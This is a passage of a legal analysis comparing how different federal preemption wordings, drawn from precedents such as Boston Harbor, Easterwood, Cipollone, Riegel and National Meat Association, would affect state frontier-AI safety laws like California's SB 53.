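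In the second case, a court had ordered a Massachusetts water agency to clean up Boston Harbor, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, and would not excuse delays caused by labor disputes. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with construction unions that included a ten-year promise not to strike. The agency then required every contractor on the project to accept the agreement, and an association of nonunion builders sued.

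The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the requirement in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. Blackmun, again writing for the Court, explained that the labor act preempts only state regulation. The Massachusetts agency owned the project, wanted it finished quickly and cheaply, and had "specifically tailored" the requirement to that job. A private owner could have made the same demand. Wisconsin, by contrast, had punished companies for conduct unrelated to how well they performed their state contracts.

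Blackmun also discussed a case in which Los Angeles had refused to renew a taxi company's license until the company settled a strike. Federal law preempted that condition. But if the city had been hiring the company's taxis to transport its own employees, it could perhaps have threatened to switch to another company unless service resumed.

The line is not always this clear. The Second Circuit upheld New York City's labor agreements for its construction projects because they closely resembled the one in *Boston Harbor*. The Seventh Circuit doubted that Illinois was acting as an owner when it promoted renewable fuels. Law professor Hartley (2002) found "deep divisions among the lower courts" over how to apply the distinction.

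#### Whether a "relates to" clause leaves room for buyers

The labor act has no express preemption clause, so a developer could argue that *Boston Harbor* does not help a state under a clause that says "relating to". The trucking statute is better evidence for the state. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the city's port required trucking companies to display a telephone number on their trucks and submit off-street parking plans. The Supreme Court accepted that the trucking clause does not reach contracts a government makes as a participant in a market. The port lost because it had backed its requirements with criminal penalties, which an ordinary business cannot impose.

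The Clean Air Act's preemption clause also uses "relating to." When the Los Angeles vehicle rules returned to the lower courts, the Ninth Circuit let them stand for vehicles that state and local governments bought for themselves.

Both test clauses prohibit states from "enforcing a law", and a state that insists on a contract term as a buyer is not obviously doing that. Reading the broad clause to cover such terms would also be hard to defend, because a state could then not even require its own software to work properly if the software used AI. The bills in Congress could settle the question, as the FRONTIER Act does by preserving state rules on the purchase and use of AI.

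### Safety conditions in state contracts

Suppose a state wants a frontier model to help dispatch ambulances. The contract requires the developer to let an independent expert test the model for errors and security weaknesses, and to report any failure within a day. These terms concern the service the state is paying for, and a private ambulance company might ask for the same ones. They would probably survive both clauses, even though the expert might examine some of the safeguards the developer also uses against catastrophes.

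Suppose a statute prohibits every state agency from buying anything from a frontier developer unless the developer publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor each year. The ban would apply to a contract for translating park leaflets as well as one for running a dam, and a developer would have to change its practices for all its models to keep any state business. Like Wisconsin's ban, this statute would use purchasing to enforce a general policy, so both clauses would probably preempt it. The state could argue that, as a buyer, it has an interest in dealing only with careful companies. That argument would be stronger if the ban covered only agencies that use AI for dangerous work.

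In *Gould*, Blackmun also had "little doubt" that Wisconsin could not have prohibited private parties from doing business with labor law violators. By the same reasoning, a state can choose the models its own public hospitals use, but it is regulating when it chooses models for private hospitals.

| State rule | Narrow test clause | Broad test clause |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals may use only AI models audited for medical accuracy | Probably survives | Falls |
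| Utilities may use only AI models whose developers have passed a catastrophic-risk audit | Probably falls | Falls |
| Utilities may not let AI control the grid without human approval | Probably survives | Falls |
| Hospitals may use only independently tested equipment and software of any kind | Survives | Probably survives |
| Chatbot operators are liable for encouraging self-harm, even if only retraining can prevent it | Survives | Falls |
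| Chatbot operators must prevent help with pathogens, and only retraining can achieve this | Probably falls | Falls |
| State contract requires safety tests for the service the state is buying | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| State refuses all business with developers that lack a framework and an auditor | Probably falls | Probably falls |

The purchasing conditions most likely to survive preemption have the least effect on other people's safety. A developer could give the state a carefully tested version of a model and sell a less cautious version to everyone else. A state that tried to prevent this by attaching conditions to the developer's other sales would no longer be acting as a buyer.

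## What narrower wording would save

Many of the forecasts so far depend on the words "relating to". Congress has used narrower wording in laws on railroads, cigarettes, medical devices, pesticides and spam, and courts have set different limits on each. Narrower wording would save many of the general laws, such as negligence law, that the test clauses put in doubt. It would save the frontier laws less often, because they regulate the subject that a clause about catastrophic risk would name.

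### "Covering": state law until a federal rule replaces it

Thomas Easterwood died in February 1988 when a CSX train hit his truck at a crossing in Cartersville, Georgia. His widow sued the railroad for negligence, claiming that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices.

The Federal Railroad Safety Act lets a state keep any law "relating to railroad safety" until the Secretary of Transportation adopts a rule "covering the subject matter" of the state's law. In the Supreme Court's *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Easterwood* (1993), all nine justices agreed that negligence law related to railroad safety, but that "covering" was a stricter term than "relating to". The railroad had to show that federal rules "substantially subsume" the subject of the state law, not merely touch on it.

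Federal rules set a maximum speed for each class of track, so they covered the widow's speed claim and preempted it, even though the Secretary may have adopted them mainly to prevent derailments. The rules on crossings mostly set conditions for states to receive federal money. Some required particular warning devices, but only for certain federally funded projects, and officials had dropped the project planned for this crossing. Her claim about warning devices therefore survived.

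A "covering" clause for AI would not preempt any state law on the day Congress passed it. California could enforce SB 53 until the Commerce Department issued its own rule on safety frameworks, which would avoid the gap that the FRONTIER Act leaves between preemption and the first federal standards. The drawback is that the department would decide how much state law survived, and if it never issued a rule, all of it would remain in force.

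The railroad act also lets states go further than federal rules to deal with "an essentially local safety hazard". That exception would do little to protect state frontier AI laws, because developers usually release a model everywhere at once.

### "Requirement": whether a jury can impose one

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette makers, which relied in their defense on two federal preemption clauses that had applied at different times.

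The first federal preemption clause for cigarettes, from 1965, provided that no "statement relating to smoking and health" could be required in advertising for properly labeled cigarettes. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), seven Supreme Court justices held that this only stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring particular warnings and did not affect damages suits. The clause was narrow despite the words "relating to" because they modified "statement".

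In 1969 Congress barred any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that state law imposed on cigarette advertising or promotion. Six justices concluded that this wording did reach damages suits. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant broke a legal duty, and a duty is a requirement. Two of the six would have blocked all the family's claims. The other four, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, went through them one at a time:

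- The clause blocked claims that the companies' advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings.
- It did not block claims that relied solely on how the companies had tested or researched their cigarettes.
- It did not block claims that the companies had broken their own express promises, because a company imposes that kind of requirement on itself.
- It did not block claims that the companies had lied or conspired to hide the facts. The duty not to deceive applies to everyone, so it is not "based on smoking and health".

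In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "based on smoking and health" in a federal preemption clause describes the state's rule, not how it is applied in a particular case. If Congress barred state requirements "based on catastrophic risk", a state could therefore still use its general fraud law against a developer that exaggerated its safety tests.

#### Riegel: general duties count too

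The word "requirement" does not protect general law when the words around it are looser. In 1996 a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on its label. Riegel and his wife sued under New York's general law on negligence and defective products.

Federal law on medical devices prohibits states from imposing any safety requirement "with respect to a device" that differs from the federal requirements or adds to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight Supreme Court justices ruled for Medtronic. Justice Scalia wrote that a state's "requirements" include its common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise, and that nothing in the clause limited it to state duties that apply only to medical devices. He also thought juries were less suited than regulators to set safety standards, because a jury sees the patient a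 device injured but not the patients it helped.

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress would take away injured patients' right to sue without saying so. Scalia replied that the clause did take away that right.

However, the federal requirement has to be specific. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved this catheter's design and label after a type of review that averages 1,200 hours, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without permission. Most new devices go through a lighter review. In 2005 the agency fully approved 32 devices and let 3,148 onto the market after the lighter review. The Court had held in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) that the lighter review and the general federal rules on manufacturing and labeling did not block negligence suits. A state can also award damages for a breach of the federal requirement itself,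 since such a claim adds nothing to federal law.

#### Durnell: an approved label

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Federal pesticide law prohibits state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's main ingredient was not likely to cause cancer.

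In *Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed the Missouri judgment. According to Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, seven justices treated the EPA-approved label as the federal requirement, so a state duty to add a warning differed from it. Durnell had argued that Missouri and federal law both simply required adequate warnings. Justice Kavanaugh thought this comparison too general, because the EPA had decided what this particular label needed. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the federal requirement was the statute's continuing ban on misbranding, which Missouri's rule matched.

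The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the ruling to help makers of nonprescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because the Court pointed out that similar clauses protect them. The ruling would help AI developers most if a federal official had approved a particular model's safeguards. A statute that only required developers to write their own safety frameworks would involve no such approval, so suits over a model's safeguards would look more like those that *Lohr* allowed. The FRONTIER Act falls between these cases, since a licensed private organization would judge the largest developers' models. A court would have to decide whether that private judgment amounted to a federal requirement.

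Justice Thomas joined the majority but doubted that an agency's action can ever preempt state law, since the Supremacy Clause mentions only the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. No other justice joined him. If the Court adopted his view, a "covering" clause would be weakened most, because it depends entirely on agency rules.

### "Expressly regulates": the spam law

The federal spam law of 2003 displaces any state statute, regulation or rule that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages". States can still prohibit falsity or deception in those messages. The law also preserves state laws on fraud and computer crime, and state laws "not specific to electronic mail", such as trespass, contract and tort law.

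Bullock reads "expressly regulates" to mean that a state law is preempted only if its text names and regulates the federal subject. With this trigger, the narrow test clause would still preempt the safety framework, audit and incident reporting duties in all three frontier laws. But a safety law for all hazardous businesses would survive, and so would a general whistleblower statute, even if an engineer used it to report a dangerous training run.

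An exception for deception, like the one in the spam law, would also let states such as California penalize a developer for lying in a safety framework it had published voluntarily, though they could not require it to publish one.

A legislature can sometimes avoid a test based on a law's text by drafting carefully, so a Congress that wanted a firm national rule on AI would probably choose different words.

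### A federal floor

Congress can also set a minimum and let states go further, as the House did in the KIDS Act, which expressly preserves state laws that give minors "greater protection". Only ordinary conflict preemption would then apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would probably preempt a state law that prohibited gaming platforms from limiting any user's spending, because the bill is meant to give minors such limits.

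A similar clause for frontier AI would leave all three state laws largely intact. Illinois could keep its yearly audits even if Congress required one only every two years. A conflict could still arise if, for example, a state required developers to publish security details that federal law barred them from disclosing.

This is the best option for the states, but it gives supporters of a single national standard almost nothing. Developers would have to follow the federal rules as well as every stricter state rule, so such a bill would lose much of the industry support that preemption attracts.

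### "Specifically regulating the development" of a model

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used a trigger, "specifically regulating", that appears in no existing preemption statute. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly regulates". He argues that courts would look at what a state law does as well as what it says, because they have done so under other preemption clauses to stop states from drafting around them.

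In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking sick cows to make them move. In response, California prohibited slaughterhouses from buying, butchering or selling animals that could not walk, and required them to kill such animals humanely at once. Federal law let slaughterhouses hold pigs that could not walk and sell their meat if an inspector approved it. It also prohibited states from adding to the federal requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations".

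The Humane Society defended the sales ban separately, arguing that meat is sold after the slaughterhouse's operations end. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the sales ban in effect ordered slaughterhouses to operate as the rest of California's law required. If sales bans escaped preemption, she reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that did not follow it.

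The earlier ban failed because of the federal clause, not because it banned sales. California's Proposition 12 is also a sales ban, covering pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, and the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* notes that Congress had adopted no statute that might displace it.

Bullock expected courts to treat the AI draft in the same way. Besides the three frontier laws, he thought four other state measures would almost certainly fall:

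- Texas's AI act, which prohibits developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, among other things;
- California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for its law on algorithmic discrimination;
- some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

He was unsure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's. These apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but in some cases only a change in the model's training could satisfy them. He worried more that preemption would block laws states would otherwise pass in the following three years, as AI became more capable.

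Some commentators read the draft as canceling only the three frontier laws and future laws like them. Bullock disagreed that the draft would have such a narrow effect, though he would have welcomed that result as policy. Under that reading, Congress would have replaced state rules on transparency, incident reports and audits with federal rules on the same subjects, which he called "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act's list of three preempted areas comes much closer to that compromise.

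#### How strong the comparison is

Bullock acknowledges that the meat clause is broader than the AI draft. It covers any added requirement for a slaughterhouse's operations and lacks the word "specifically". A state could argue that this word limits the draft to laws aimed at development. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, supports that reading because it describes the preempted laws as those "specifically targeting" the development of AI models.

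The pig case also differs from the harder AI cases. California's sales ban helped enforce direct commands to slaughterhouses in the same statute, while a law that holds chatbot operators responsible for what their products tell children may contain no commands about training.

Kagan also distinguished laws in other states that banned the slaughter of horses for food. She took no view on whether they were valid, but noted that they worked "at a remove" from the slaughterhouse, because no horses would arrive there. By the same reasoning, a ban on companion chatbots for children would interfere less with development than a law that allowed only chatbots trained in a certain way.

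Bullock is probably right that a court would not let a state regulate training under another name. His "almost certainly" is more convincing for Texas than for California's AB 2013, because Texas prohibits certain kinds of development, while AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data without specifying which data to use.

### Where development ends

The draft's trigger depended on a line between developing a model and deploying it, but its definitions did not make that line easy to draw. Development included deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy, so a state rule on when a company may release a model would have regulated development, even though most people would call it a deployment rule. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists where to draw this line among the important questions the bill raises.

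Just Security gives three examples that do not fit on either side:

- A state requires companies to audit their training data for bias before they release a model. The data belongs to development, but the rule is meant to protect the people who will later deal with the finished product.
- A state makes developers report their safety tests without requiring them to run any. Testing is part of development, while the report is a statement to the public.
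- An AI agent adjusts its own parameters while it works for a customer, so development and use happen at the same time.

Ordinary product updates raise the same problem. Under the draft, fine-tuning counted as development only if it happened before deployment. A company that fine-tunes a model already on sale could be developing a new model or maintaining an old one. The draft's definition of "substantial modification" might have settled some of these cases.

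Internal use is another difficulty, because a developer's staff may use a model for months before its public release. The sponsors' summary refers to "internal and external deployment decisions", which suggests that internal use counts as deployment. On that reading, a state could regulate how a developer uses an unreleased model internally, but not how it decides whether the model is ready for that use.

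A state with a choice would write its laws about finished products, and developers would argue that each law was really about training. Courts could settle these disputes only one law at a time, so the draft's three-year term might end before they had settled many.

### One duty and one lawsuit under each wording

The comparison below uses SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and a negligence suit by the families of the two patients who died in the imagined attack on the Fresno hospital. The families claim the developer's weak security let thieves copy the model's weights.

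This comparison assumes that each wording applies to frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, except "specifically regulating", which keeps the draft's own subject. Each wording comes with the saving language that Congress or the sponsors attached to it. The comparison also assumes that federal rules require large developers to publish safety frameworks and protect their weights from theft, but do not prescribe how.

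| Wording | SB 53's framework duty | Negligence suit over stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Relating to" | Falls | Contested |
| "Covering", before the federal rules take effect | Survives | Survives |
| "Covering", after they take effect | Falls | Probably survives |
| "Requirement" in addition to or different from federal ones | Probably falls, except where it matches the federal duty | Probably survives |
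| "Expressly regulates" | Falls | Survives |
| "Specifically regulating the development" of a model | Probably falls | Survives |
| Federal floor | Survives | Survives |

Once the federal rules exist, a "covering" clause preempts the framework duty because both address the same subject. The families' suit has a better chance. The developer would argue that the federal rules cover weight security too, but a general instruction to protect weights looks more like the general crossing rules in *Easterwood* than the fixed speed limits. If the Commerce Department prescribed particular security measures, the suit would probably fail.

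Under the "requirement" wording, California could not ask for more than federal law does, but it could probably enforce the parts of SB 53's duty that are the same. The "relating to" wording would preempt even an identical state duty. For the families, the main danger is *Durnell*. If a federal official had approved the developer's security plan, a jury could not find the plan inadequate without adding to what federal law required.

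The wording "specifically regulating" would probably preempt the framework duty because most of that duty concerns testing and decisions before release, although California might keep the parts that cover models already in use. The families' suit survives because the draft expressly exempted common-law remedies. It would probably survive even without that exemption, since negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development.
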